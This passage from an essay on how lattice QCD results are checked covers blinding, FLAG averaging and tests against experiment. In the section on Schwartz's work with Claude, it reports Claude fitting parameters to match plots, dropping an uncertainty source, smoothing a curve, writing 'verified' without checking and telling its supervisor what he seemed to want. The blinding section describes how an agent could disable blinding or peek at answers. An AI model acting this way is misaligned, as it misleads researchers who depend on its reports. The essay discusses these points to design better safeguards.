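### Data that people have seen before

Blinding is harder when the analysts can look up the original numbers. The Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations met this problem in *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2024), where they reused earlier data at a lattice spacing of 0.15 fm. Their general formula was

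$$a^{\text{blind}}=\alpha\,a+\beta$$

For the largest contribution, the researchers multiplied a normalisation constant by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. The constant enters squared, so the contribution is multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ between 0.64 and 1.44, and a true value of 200 could appear as anything from 128 to 288. For the reused data, they also added a random shift $\beta$ of up to one standard deviation in either direction. This makes it only slightly harder to find $\alpha$ by dividing the blinded result by the old one. If the old result had an error of 1%, the division would still give $\alpha$ to within 1%.

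*Muon g-2* (2024) describes blinding for the collider-based calculation of the HVP, in which all the input measurements already exist. The software alters both the overall size of the combined data and how they vary with energy. It uses different alterations for the plots and the calculated quantities, and it never saves the unaltered combined data.

Alexandrou and colleagues added time-dependent shifts to $G(t)$, built from terms that look like the contributions of extra particle states. Each of their three teams received a different set of shifts, and not even the number of fictitious states was revealed until the end. These shifts, unlike a constant factor, leave the effects of the finite box unchanged. Someone could have worked out a constant factor by comparing those effects with the theoretical prediction.

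### Errors that stay hidden

If a method gives $Q+\delta$ instead of $Q$, the blinded result is $\lambda(Q+\delta)$, and the error $\delta$ remains after the factor is removed. BMW's teams reached agreement in every case, but they shared the assumption about the Omega baryon that a referee later questioned. Referees also pointed out that the corrections for electric charge and unequal quark masses used slightly inconsistent definitions of the time ranges. They doubted that it was valid for some of the continuum extrapolations to replace $a^2$ with a quantity related to the extra pions of staggered quarks.

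BMW redid the affected calculations blind. It settled the new procedure without knowing the new values, but, as Boccaletti and colleagues acknowledge, it did know the old ones. BMW also already knew the result when it enlarged the uncertainty on the collider-based part. Blinding therefore gave weaker protection than in the original analysis, but none of these changes moved the answer much, so there is little reason to suspect that BMW steered it.

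### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

AI systems can also work towards an expected answer. In *Vibe Physics* (March 2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a perturbative QCD calculation involving the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. At the Sudakov shoulder, a point in the C-parameter's distribution, the usual series of corrections breaks down, and physicists have to add up the largest terms from every order. Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself.

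Schwartz's rule was to give Claude only text prompts and never edit its files. Claude, GPT and Gemini helped draw up a plan with 102 tasks. After three days, Claude had finished 65 of them and written a 20-page draft with convincing plots. The project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates he would have needed three to five months without AI.

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. He had also asked for an uncertainty band that combined three sources, but Claude dropped one as too variable and then altered the curve to make it smoother. When he asked for checks, Claude sometimes wrote "verified" without checking anything, or produced documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

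The most serious mistake was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't spot the problem right away. He needed hours to confirm what was wrong, but Claude then needed only a short prompt to derive the missing piece and correct the rest.

Hiding the scale of the comparison data would have prevented only some of this:

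| What Claude did | Effect of a hidden factor |
|---|---|
| Adjusted parameters until the plots matched | Would have made it harder to match the size of the curve, but not its shape |
| Dropped a source of uncertainty that looked too large | None, because the band would have had the same relative width |
| Smoothed the curve | None, because a factor doesn't affect smoothness |
| Wrote "verified" without checking | None |
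| Used a formula from a different system | None |

To prevent the problem with the uncertainty band, Schwartz would have needed to fix the list of variations in advance and have a separate program apply all of them. Lattice groups also fix their choices before they see the answer, and here that would have mattered more than the hidden number.

Blinding would also have made debugging harder. Early on, Claude struggled with factors of two in the normalisation of its results. Comparing theory with a simulation is a good way to find such mistakes, but a hidden factor would have concealed them. To avoid this, an agent could debug on a case with a known answer and see only blinded data for the new one.

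The field's standard checks were more useful. Claude couldn't choose which ones to run, but once Schwartz named them, it did each in about five minutes, and each revealed bugs. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

### Schwartz's later account

By October 2026 Schwartz was more positive. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), he writes that models now know more, make fewer mistakes and have better ideas, though many academics still find them disappointing in their own work. He had stopped "fighting Claude" and started looking for problems that suited it. That led to a toolkit of programs for exact calculations, which he describes in *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026).

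In BootLoops, the language model plans the calculation and runs the programs, and the programs compute every number and symbol. When the calculation requires a new routine, the model writes one and tests it on cases with known answers. Separate code checks important steps. Once the toolkit has found a formula for an integral, it can compare the formula with a direct numerical evaluation, to hundreds of digits if necessary.

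With that many digits, adjusting a formula until it matches no longer works. Suppose a formula adds up ten known constants, each multiplied by a whole number of up to three digits. There are roughly $10^{30}$ such formulas, so one of them could match about 30 digits of almost any number by chance. If the formula also matches the next 170 digits, which nobody used to find it, chance is not a reasonable explanation. That match is much stronger evidence than a smooth curve that passes near some simulated points.

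Schwartz writes that "no result rests on the model's judgment", which is true of the arithmetic. But the model still proposes which functions the answer may contain, and Claude wrote many of the programs. As with the nine-loop amplitude, the model could make the same conceptual mistake in both calculations even if their code is separate. The toolkit's problems are also very different from the C-parameter calculation, so success on them doesn't show that a newer Claude would leave an ugly uncertainty band unchanged.

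### Many analysts, one data set

Even honest analysts who make no mistakes can get different answers from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread, so hiding the expected answer would probably not have brought their estimates much closer together.

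In a 2022 study by Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some found large negative effects and others large positive ones. The organisers catalogued every analytical decision they could identify, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

AI agents disagree too. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), 150 agents running Claude Code tested the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Their estimates varied considerably, partly because they measured the same thing in different ways, and two versions of Claude consistently favored different methods. Written criticism from other AI agents hardly reduced the spread. Showing the agents highly rated example papers reduced it by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same type of measure, but apparently because they imitated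 the examples, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The prompt can also affect the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), changing the agents' model or assigned persona shifted their conclusions, and the differences remained after an AI auditor had removed the faulty analyses.

This variation is a bigger problem when one agent can run many analyses with little effort. If 20 defensible analyses give results that follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that reports only the highest result exaggerates the effect without making a technical mistake. Multiplying the results by a hidden positive factor doesn't prevent this, because the highest result is still the highest. Hiding the direction of the effect would work better. In the football study, for example, someone could have decided by a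 secret coin toss whether to swap the labels for light and dark skin. An agent looking for a large effect would then not know which end of the range to choose.

### Blinding an agent

A language model may have read every published value of the HVP, and no instruction can reliably make it ignore them. A hidden factor makes that knowledge much less useful, as it does for a physicist. But the blinding works only if the agent can't find the original data, because an agent with internet access could compare a blinded data set with a published one in seconds.

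The agent also must not have access to the key. The Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations left their stored data unaltered and applied the factors through a setting in the software. This lets them remove the blinding completely at the end, but an agent that can edit the code could switch the blinding off, perhaps while fixing an unrelated bug. If the factor comes from a hash of a team's name, an agent that can run the script can calculate it. For agents, the original data and the key should be on a separate system that releases only blinded data, accepts a finished analysis and records every request to see the answer. Without that record, an agent could look at the answer, discard the analysis and start again undetected.

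The person instructing the agent should also be blinded. Schwartz found that when he kept pressing Claude to think harder, it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want. A supervisor who asks for another check only when a number looks wrong tells the agent which numbers look right.

A repeat analysis is easier to blind with agents than with people. When BMW had to repeat part of its analysis, everyone already knew the old result. A laboratory can start a new copy of an agent without access to the earlier files or conversation, and that copy will not know the result unless the result has been published and added to the training data. RBC/UKQCD needed five teams of physicists to get separate blinded analyses, whereas a laboratory could run fifty agents. But fifty copies of one model could all use the same wrong formula, and their results would then agree once someone removed the blinding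 factors.

An experiment could measure how much blinding helps. Researchers would plant an error that moves a result onto its published value, then give half the agents the real data and half the blinded data. If the agents with blinded data found the error more often, the others probably stopped checking when they saw the expected number. To test for a shared wrong method, the researchers could plant a plausible but incorrect formula in the background material. Blinding should not change how often the agents find the incorrect formula.

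## Averaging by a community panel

More than twenty lattice values exist for $f_K/f_\pi$, a ratio that compares how readily two kinds of meson, kaons and pions, decay into a muon and a neutrino. They come from simulations with different lattice spacings, quark masses and box sizes, and some are much better than others. A physicist who only wants to use the ratio needs to know which values to trust and how to combine them. A panel of specialists, the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), has worked on this since 2007. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (2026) describes FLAG as a central example of how the lattice community validates its results.

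### From stars to colours

While FLAG was still working on its grading scheme, Lellouch (2009) proposed a personal one in *Kaon physics*. It gave each calculation one to three stars on each of seven criteria: publication, the grid equations, the quark loops included, renormalisation, the extrapolation to real quark masses, the extrapolation to zero spacing, and the size of the box.

The stars were mainly a guide for readers. Lellouch's average for $f_K/f_\pi$ included two published calculations that used only one lattice spacing and so earned one star for the continuum extrapolation. It left out a preliminary BMW result that had three stars for everything except publication. Lellouch admitted that the rules might have to be relaxed at first, because so few complete calculations existed. The average had an error of 0.8%.

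FLAG's first edition came out in 2010 and used colours. A second averaging group had started at about the same time, and the two merged into a group of 28 members for the 2013 edition (Della Morte, 2015, *Lattice Inputs to Flavor Physics*). Further editions followed in 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. The latest, by Aoki and colleagues, has 437 pages and 189 tables and covers papers up to 30 April 2024. FLAG arranged a meeting in Edinburgh on 11 May 2026 to discuss its future directions (FLAG notice, 2026).

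### Who gives the grades

The people best able to judge a lattice calculation usually belong to the collaboration that produced it or to a competing one. To limit these conflicts of interest, FLAG divides the work among eight working groups, and the members of each group must come from different collaborations. Authors generally don't review or grade their own papers. FLAG also consults collaborations about the grades their calculations receive, so they can correct any misreading.

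Outside reviewers read the full draft. Each section gets one lattice expert and one physicist from outside the field, except the section on scale setting, which gets only the lattice expert. The reviewers are not anonymous and discuss their comments with the working group. An advisory board, with members from America, Europe and Asia or Oceania, must approve the final version.

### The current criteria

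For each main source of systematic error, a calculation gets a green star if its settings allow satisfactory control, a green circle if they allow a reasonable estimate, and a red square otherwise. Aoki and colleagues give these limits, where $M$ is the mass of the lightest simulated pion and $L$ is the length of the box:

| | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice spacing | At least three spacings, at least two of them below 0.1 fm, and $(a_{\max}/a_{\min})^2\ge2$ | At least two spacings, at least one of them below 0.1 fm, and $(a_{\max}/a_{\min})^2\ge1.4$ |
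| Quark mass | $M$ below 200 MeV and at least three pion masses; or two pion masses, one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV and the other below 200 MeV | $M$ from 200 to 400 MeV and at least three pion masses; or two pion masses with $M$ below 200 MeV; or one pion mass within 10 MeV of 135 MeV |
| Volume | $(M/200\text{ MeV})^2\,e^{4-ML}<1$, or at least three volumes | $(M/200\text{ MeV})^2\,e^{3-ML}<1$, or at least two volumes |
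| Renormalisation | Non-perturbative | Perturbation theory to one loop or more, with a reasonable estimate of the missing terms |

The spacing limits assume that the leading grid errors are proportional to $a^2$. If they are proportional to $a$, the calculation needs one more spacing. The volume limits assume boxes longer than 2 fm. They include the squared factor because lighter pions interact more weakly, so a 135 MeV pion needs only $ML=3.2$ for a star, while a 200 MeV pion needs $ML=4$. Renormalisation matters only for quantities, such as quark masses, whose values depend on the convention for removing infinities.

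The panel applies additional criteria to some quantities. For protons and neutrons, for example, it grades how well a calculation removes contamination from heavier states.

Since 2016 the colours have described only the simulation's settings. A group could get green stars on every criterion and still analyse its data badly, so the working groups discuss the quality of each analysis in the text.

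### What one red square does

A single red square keeps a result out of the average, however good its other grades are. One excluded a 2022 result from the PACS collaboration for $f_+(0)$, a number that physicists need to interpret the decay of a kaon into a pion and two lighter particles. PACS simulated a box almost 11 fm long with quarks at their real masses and got 0.9615, with a statistical error of 0.0010, the smallest of any comparable result.

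PACS used two lattice spacings, 0.085 and 0.063 fm. The square of their ratio is 1.8, which would normally earn a green circle. But PACS represented the weak force on the grid in a way that allows errors proportional to $a$, so it needed a third spacing. The result got a red square for the continuum extrapolation, and FLAG left it out of its average. In PACS's own error budget, this choice of representation produced the largest systematic error, +0.0047 and −0.0006, which supports the panel's concern.

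FLAG has two further requirements that it doesn't colour-code. The result must have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or be a simple update of one that has. In the 2024 edition, FLAG made an exception for two papers submitted before the closing date but published after it. The error budget must also be complete. FLAG excludes a result from its averages if it has only a statistical error or obviously ignores an important source of error, even if it has no red squares.

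FLAG then sorts the remaining results by the quark loops they include. It averages calculations with up, down and strange loops separately from those that also have charm loops.

### The weighted average

Each result $x_i$ with total error $\sigma_i$ gets a weight proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$:

$$\omega_i=\frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},\qquad \bar x=\sum_i\omega_i x_i$$

If the results are independent, the error of the average is $1/\sqrt{\sum_j1/\sigma_j^2}$. Take three invented results:

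| Result | $1/\sigma^2$ | Weight | $(x-\bar x)^2/\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 ± 0.2 | 25.0 | 59% | 0.51 |
| 10.6 ± 0.3 | 11.1 | 26% | 2.32 |
| 9.9 ± 0.4 | 6.25 | 15% | 0.37 |

The average is 10.14 ± 0.15. The last column adds up to $\chi^2=3.2$. Three results with one fitted average leave two degrees of freedom, so $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom is 1.6, where about 1 would be typical. Whenever this number exceeds 1, FLAG multiplies the error by its square root. The square root here is 1.26, so the average becomes 10.14 ± 0.19.

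Chance alone would produce this much disagreement about one time in five, so the correction is fairly cautious. But it does not identify which result is wrong or move the average. If 10.6 were exactly right and the other two groups had made the same mistake, the average would still be off by 2.4 times the widened error.

The working group may also enlarge the error of a single result that relies heavily on its continuum extrapolation. If the extrapolation covers $\delta$ standard errors, and $\delta$ is more than 3, the group may multiply the error by $1+2(\delta-3)/3$, which triples it when $\delta=6$.

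Sometimes the panel doesn't trust the error the formula gives. Rainer Sommer, a member of the working group on the strong coupling, describes one such case in *Determining the strong coupling* (Pich, Rojo and colleagues, 2018). The weighted average of several methods had an error of 0.00057. Sommer considered this too optimistic because the errors came mostly from missing terms in perturbation theory, and such errors don't behave like independent random ones. The group instead used 0.00081, the smallest error of any single method. FLAG calls such a number an estimate rather than an average.

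### Results that share configurations

Generating configurations takes a lot of computer time, so collaborations often analyse ones that others have made. Suppose two groups use the same configurations. Each has a statistical error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 0.3 that is unrelated to the other group's, for a total of 0.5. If the results were independent, their average would have an error of $0.5/\sqrt2=0.35$. But if the configurations happen to give a high value, they do so for both groups, and averaging doesn't reduce the statistical error.

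FLAG assumes that any error two results share is completely correlated. It multiplies the shared parts of their errors to get a covariance, $C_{12}=0.4\times0.4=0.16$, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are the squared total errors. The error of the average then follows from

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{i,j}\omega_i\,\omega_j\,C_{ij}=\tfrac14\,(0.25+0.25+2\times0.16)=0.205$$

which gives $\sigma=0.45$, only slightly better than one group's 0.5. With $N$ such groups, the formula becomes

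$$\sigma^2=0.16+\frac{0.09}{N}$$

Even a hundred groups could not get the error below 0.40. The same would be true of a hundred AI agents analysing one data set.

The correction applies only to the error. FLAG still computes the weights as if the results were independent, so a set of configurations used in many results has more influence on the average than it should.

### The decay-constant ratio in the 2024 review

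The 2024 review lists ten results for $f_K/f_\pi$ from simulations with charm loops. FLAG excluded five:

- Two conference reports, from 2010 and 2011, had only statistical errors.
- A third conference report, from the ETM collaboration in 2013, gave way to ETM's published 2014 result.
- Two published results from the MILC programme, from 2013 and 2014, gave way to its 2017 analysis.

ETM's 2021 result had missed the previous edition because no journal had published it in time. It entered in 2024, which made five:

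| Result | Value and total error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab Lattice and MILC, 2017 | 1.1944 ± 0.0019 | 46% |
| HPQCD, 2013 | 1.1916 ± 0.0022 | 36% |
| CalLat, 2020 | 1.1942 ± 0.0045 | 9% |
| ETM, 2021 | 1.1957 ± 0.0045 | 9% |
| ETM, 2014 | 1.184 ± 0.016 | under 1% |

The 2017 paper gave 1.1950 with an asymmetric error. FLAG made the error symmetric and lowered the value by half the difference between the upper and lower errors.

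The weighted average is 1.1934, and $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom is 0.4, so the error does not need to be enlarged to account for disagreement among the results. If all five results were independent, the error would be 0.0013. However, the top three share some configurations, so FLAG treats their statistical errors as completely correlated. The top two also use the same kind of quark, and FLAG treats their systematic errors as completely correlated too. These correlations raise the error to 0.0019.

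That is no smaller than the error of the 2017 result alone. The other four results still provide a check, especially ETM's, which used different quarks and different configurations. The average of seven other results, from simulations without charm loops, is 1.1916 ± 0.0034, which also agrees. The error of the main average is now 0.16%, a fifth of what it was in Lellouch's survey.

### The Particle Data Group

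Particle physicists usually look up measured values in the *Review of Particle Physics*, which the Particle Data Group (PDG) compiles. FLAG modelled its outside review on the PDG's, and both groups widen an error when results disagree. According to Sommer, the main difference is that FLAG sets numerical criteria that a calculation must pass. Such criteria are easier to set for lattice results, because every simulation has a spacing, a pion mass and a box size, while different kinds of experiment have no common list like this. Sommer would still like similar criteria for the strong coupling, such as a minimum energy at which physicists may rely on perturbation theory.

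For the strong coupling, the PDG instead sorts the results into six fields and takes a plain mean of the values and of the errors in each (Rabbertz 2025). For the three invented results above, this would give 10.17 ± 0.30 rather than 10.14 ± 0.19. The error is larger, but no group can dominate a field by claiming a very small error.

The PDG then combines the six fields. If they agree better than expected from their errors, it assumes they are correlated and increases the correlation until $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom reaches 1. FLAG instead looks for correlations by checking which configurations and methods each paper used, which is more informative but misses any connection that the papers don't mention. The PDG leaves FLAG's lattice value out of this average, so physicists can compare the two.

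### Objections

The limits are conventions, and a small difference in lattice spacing can change a rating. A calculation with spacings of 0.090 and 0.076 fm is rated a green circle, but changing the second spacing to 0.077 fm lowers the rating to a red square. Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are "subjective and evolving".

An apparent conflict with the Standard Model of particle physics depends partly on FLAG's rule about how many lattice spacings are enough, which excludes PACS's result. Physicists use $f_+(0)$ to work out how strongly the up quark couples to the strange quark, and the Standard Model requires the squares of the up quark's three couplings to add up to 1. With FLAG's average for simulations without charm loops, they add up to 0.9982 ± 0.0007, which is 2.5 standard errors too low. With PACS's value, they would add up to about 0.9989, closing more than a third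 of the gap. PACS's upward error is large enough that its result doesn't contradict the average.

FLAG's criteria apply to a simulation's settings, not its result, so it would be hard to design them to favour a particular value. This safeguard is weaker than blinding, because panel members know the published values when they revise the limits. The review also lists excluded results with their grades, so readers who prefer other limits can calculate their own averages.

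I would worry more about results that pass. The main box in BMW's muon calculation easily meets the condition for a green star, yet the correction for its size was more than three times the total error of the 2020 result. A group that relied on the usual limit could have missed this. (FLAG does not average the HVP, which has its own panel.)

A panel of established experts may also favour established methods. In 2018, a new method of calculating the strong coupling from the eigenvalues of the quark equations failed the continuum criterion, as new methods often do before anyone has run them on fine grids. But a group can meet that criterion by running more simulations, without persuading the panel that its method is respectable. FLAG has also relaxed a rule that proved too strict. In 2010 it gave a red square to every result that used one-loop renormalisation, and in 2013 it began accepting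 those with a reasonable error estimate.

Large collaborations have a more lasting advantage in how the averages are weighted. In the average of $f_+(0)$ from simulations with charm loops, one result from Fermilab Lattice and MILC has about 85% of the weight. Aoki and colleagues say they would welcome an independent calculation of similar precision.

Groups that don't work blind may also drift towards the published average. If so, results should agree more closely than their errors predict. The seven $f_K/f_\pi$ results without charm loops do, with a $\chi^2$ of about 1.1 where 6 would be typical. Chance would produce a value that low only about one time in 60. The five results with charm loops have a $\chi^2$ of 1.6 where 4 would be typical, and chance would produce a value that low about one time in five. Overestimated systematic errors would produce the same pattern, so the close agreement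 is not good evidence of drift, but it doesn't rule drift out.

FLAG does not require blind analysis, which would be the most direct protection. Comparing intermediate results would also help, because a group that stops checking when its final answer looks right may still have wrong intermediate values. Tsang (2025) suggests benchmark quantities for such comparisons in heavy-quark calculations in *Status and outlook of quark flavour physics* and argues that even well-explored quantities need careful scrutiny.

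People who use an average may never look at the papers behind it. This deprives the original authors of credit and makes it less rewarding to do another independent calculation. FLAG asks readers to cite the original papers, lists them beside every average, and provides reference files on its website.

Users who take only an average and its error also lose information about how many results support it. *2025 update on $\varepsilon_K$ in the Standard Model with lattice QCD inputs* (2025) takes one of its main inputs, a number called $\hat B_K$, from FLAG. FLAG gives 0.7533 ± 0.0091 without charm loops and 0.717 ± 0.024 with them. The kaon analysis uses the first value because its formula assumes three kinds of quark. Five papers contributed to the first value and only one to the second, which FLAG also calls an average. Aoki and colleagues warn that agreement among several methods justifies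 more confidence than a single result does, and that the quoted errors do not reflect this.

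## Tests against measurement

A mistake shared by every group behind a FLAG average also affects the average. A laboratory measurement can expose it, because the experimenters use none of the lattice groups' code, configurations or approximations. A match is stronger evidence when the lattice physicists did not already know the measured value. Reproducing a published value is the easiest test to pass, predicting a value that nobody has measured well is harder, and correctly contradicting an accepted value is harder still. BMW's calculation for the muon has come closest to passing this last test.

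### Reproducing known values

Physicists tune the quark masses and the coupling so that certain calculated quantities match experiment. The test is whether the same settings also give the right values for other quantities.

Several US and UK collaborations reported a broad test of this kind in *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* (Davies, Follana and colleagues, 2003). They tuned five parameters: a common mass for the up and down quarks, the masses of the strange, charm and bottom quarks, and the coupling. They set these using the measured masses of four mesons and one energy gap in the upsilon, a bottom quark bound to its antiquark. They then calculated nine other quantities, including the decay constants of the pion and kaon, a combination of baryon masses, and several more energy gaps in heavy mesons. All nine agreed with experiment to within errors of 3% or less.

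The test is convincing because the team also did the calculation without quark loops, in the quenched approximation, and got worse results. These differed from the measured values by as much as 10% to 15%, and by 20% to 30% with other choices of input, which shows that the test could detect a wrong theory.

The team also checked whether the simulation was consistent with itself. The strong coupling they extract shouldn't depend on which energy gap they use to find the lattice spacing. Without quark loops, two choices of gap gave 0.177 and 0.168, about ten standard deviations apart. With the most realistic loops at the same spacing, both choices gave 0.234.

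The team restricted the nine quantities to ones it called "gold-plated", which experimenters had measured to better than 1% and which involve only stable or very long-lived particles. That rule is sensible, since unstable particles are difficult to handle in a small box. But six of the nine results came from a single lattice spacing, so FLAG's criteria would now exclude them, and the lightest simulated quarks were three times too heavy. Agreement within 3% shows only that the combined errors were small in these cases, not that they were under control. *The Physics of Charm*, a review by experimenters, points out that the measurements already existed when the lattice groups did their calculations.

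BMW's 2008 calculation of light hadron masses, mentioned in the section on error budgets, was more thorough. In *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009) needed only the masses of the pion, the kaon and the Xi baryon as inputs. They used three lattice spacings from 0.065 to 0.125 fm and pions as light as 190 MeV. They also included unstable particles such as the rho and the Delta, and corrected for the effect of the box on them. The table gives their results in MeV, with statistical and systematic errors combined.

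| Particle | Measured | Calculated | Difference in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 775 | 775 ± 32 | 0.0 |
| K* | 894 | 906 ± 15 | 0.8 |
| Proton and neutron | 939 | 936 ± 33 | 0.1 |
| Lambda | 1,116 | 1,114 ± 16 | 0.1 |
| Sigma | 1,191 | 1,169 ± 23 | 0.9 |
| Delta | 1,232 | 1,248 ± 115 | 0.1 |
| Sigma* | 1,385 | 1,427 ± 58 | 0.7 |
| Xi* | 1,533 | 1,565 ± 30 | 1.1 |
| Omega | 1,672 | 1,676 ± 25 | 0.2 |

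The team repeated the analysis with the Omega as the third input instead of the Xi, and the results again agreed with experiment. The proton's mass is a particularly good test because the inputs contribute little to it directly. About 95% of the mass is the energy of the confined quarks and gluons, which only the simulation can calculate.

Eight of the nine masses are within one error bar of experiment, where about six would be typical. All nine come from the same configurations, so this could easily be chance, or the error bars could be a little too large. The errors range from 1.4% to 9%, so a mistake that shifted every mass by half a per cent would have gone unnoticed. For the muon, physicists can tolerate an error of at most half a per cent.

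### Predictions

Davies and colleagues ended their 2003 paper by challenging their own field to predict the decays of charmed mesons to within a few per cent before CLEO-c, an experiment at Cornell University, measured them. Physicists wanted to use lattice results for mesons containing bottom quarks, where they often have no separate measurement to compare with. *An Experimenter's View of Lattice QCD* explains that CLEO-c's tests on charmed mesons would show how far to trust the same methods for bottom mesons.

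The lattice groups predicted the decay constant of the D meson, the mass of the B_c meson, and how one D-meson decay depends on the momentum carried off by the lighter particles (Kronfeld, Allison and colleagues, 2005, *Predictions from Lattice QCD*). Experiments then supported all three predictions. The predicted decay constant was 201 ± 17 MeV, and CLEO-c measured 223 ± 17 MeV, a difference of about 0.9 times the combined error. Each value had an error of about 8%, so the test was much less precise than the few per cent sought in the 2003 paper.

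The mass of the B_c meson, a charm quark bound to a bottom antiquark, looks like a much sharper success. *Precision measurement of the B_c^+ meson mass* (2020), by the LHCb collaboration, gives the first measured value, which the CDF experiment at Fermilab obtained in 1998. It also gives a later lattice result. *Predictions with Lattice QCD* describes the 2004 prediction and CDF's response to it.

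| | Mass in MeV |
|---|---|
| CDF, 1998 | 6,400 ± 411 |
| Lattice prediction, November 2004 | 6,304 ± 12, and up to 18 higher |
| CDF, soon afterwards | 6,287 ± 5 |
| Average of CDF and another Fermilab experiment, 2009 | 6,276 ± 4 |
| Later lattice calculation | 6,278 ± 7 |

The prediction was more than twenty times as precise as the only published measurement, and CDF's new value agreed with it, differing by 1.3 combined errors. The agreement got worse as the measurements improved. By 2009 the gap was 28 MeV, or 2.2 combined errors, and *Properties of Heavy B Hadrons* (2009) remarked that the measurements were starting to "challenge" the lattice value. The lattice groups had also allowed for an extra grid error that could raise the predicted mass by up to 18 MeV but not lower it, and the true mass turned out to be lower than predicted. The later lattice calculation agrees well with the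 measured mass, but that mass had already been published.

The prediction missed the measured mass of 6,276 MeV by 28 MeV, or 0.4%, but most of the predicted mass did not come from the simulation. The groups calculated how far the B_c lies above the average of two known masses, about 3,069 MeV for charm bound to anticharm and 9,460 MeV for the upsilon. That average is 6,264 MeV, so the lattice calculation supplied only the remaining 40 MeV. The measured difference is about 12 MeV, so the average alone would have been a closer prediction. Older models of quarks in a potential, which took much less computation, had predicted 6,247 to 6,286 MeV, a range that contains the measured value.

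Without quark loops, the remainder would have been three or four times larger, and the predicted mass would have clearly disagreed with experiment. The B_c mass is therefore good evidence that the quark loops were right, but weak evidence that the lattice method was better than the alternatives.

A test like this is harder to set up for an AI system. A language model's training data may include the published values, so an agent's result is a prediction only if the measurement came after the training data ended, or if the measured value was unavailable to the agent for some other reason. The B_c example also suggests comparing the agent's result with a simple guess before treating agreement within 0.4% as impressive.

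### The muon consensus of 2020

A muon acts like a small magnet. In the simplest quantum theory its strength, called $g$, is exactly 2, and particles that briefly appear around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Physicists quote the excess as

$$a_\mu=\frac{g-2}{2}$$

Experimenters measure about 11,659,207 in units of $10^{-10}$, which apply to all the muon values below unless another unit is given. Electromagnetism accounts for 11,658,472 of this and the weak force for 15. The HVP adds about 700 and contributes most of the theoretical uncertainty. A smaller strong-force effect, light-by-light scattering, adds about 11. Undiscovered particles could also contribute, which is why physicists have worked so hard on this number.

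In 2017 theorists and experimenters formed the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative to agree on a single predicted value, and in 2020 they published a White Paper. They took the HVP from collider data. When an electron and a positron collide with total energy $E$, they sometimes produce hadrons. Let $R(E)$ be how often this happens compared with the production of a pair of muons. The correlation $G(t)$ that lattice groups get from a simulation then follows from the measurements:

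$$G(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac{E^2R(E)}{12\pi^2}\,e^{-Et}\,dE$$

Putting this $G(t)$ into the integral from the section on error budgets gives the HVP without simulation. About three quarters of the value comes from energies below 0.9 GeV, mostly from collisions that produce two pions. *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (Wittig, 2025) gives the consensus value as 693.1 ± 4.0.

With that value, theory and experiment disagreed. For years, a measurement at Brookhaven National Laboratory had been more than three standard errors above the prediction. Fermilab's first result, in 2021, raised the discrepancy to 4.2 standard errors, and its second, in 2023, raised it to about 5, the usual threshold for announcing a discovery.

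### One outlying calculation

BMW's 2020 result was 707.5 ± 5.5, which was 14.4 above the consensus and within two standard errors of the value needed to explain the muon experiment without new particles. Stokes and colleagues recall that the result surprised the collaboration.

Physicists had good reasons not to accept BMW's result at once. It differed from the consensus by only 2.1 times the combined error, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 28. No other lattice group could check it, because most of their errors were around 2%, or 14 units, the same size as the gap. Their results agreed with both BMW and the collider value, so they weren't evidence for one over the other. BMW's correction for the finite box, about 18 units, was also larger than the gap, so a modest mistake in that correction could have explained a good part of the disagreement.

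The consensus, by contrast, drew on several experiments and separate analyses of their data. Two of the experiments, KLOE in Italy and BaBar in California, gave conflicting results for the two-pion collisions, but the White Paper had enlarged its error estimate to allow for this.

The HVP also influences how the strength of electromagnetism changes with energy, which physicists have tested precisely in other experiments. As *Muon g-2* recounts, some worried that BMW's larger value would fix one disagreement but create another with these tests. Physicists had to work out that it doesn't, because the muon is sensitive mainly to low energies and the other tests depend much more on high ones.

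This caution was reasonable, but it would have been a poor basis for grading calculations. A referee or AI checker that scored calculations in 2021 by their distance from the accepted value would have ranked BMW's near the bottom and the 2018 calculation by Blum and colleagues, which combined lattice and collider data to get 692.5 ± 2.7, near the top.

### Why the muon experiment could not decide

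It is tempting to think that the muon experiment itself could settle the matter, since BMW's value came close to it. The difficulty is that the experiment measures only a sum:

$$a_\mu=a_{\text{electromagnetic}}+a_{\text{weak}}+a_{\text{HVP}}+a_{\text{light-by-light}}+a_{\text{new}}$$

Theorists know the electromagnetic and weak terms very well, and the light-by-light term well enough. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, the HVP and any contribution from new particles. With current values for the other terms, an HVP of 717 and no new particles gives the measured number, but so does an HVP of 693 with new particles that add 24.

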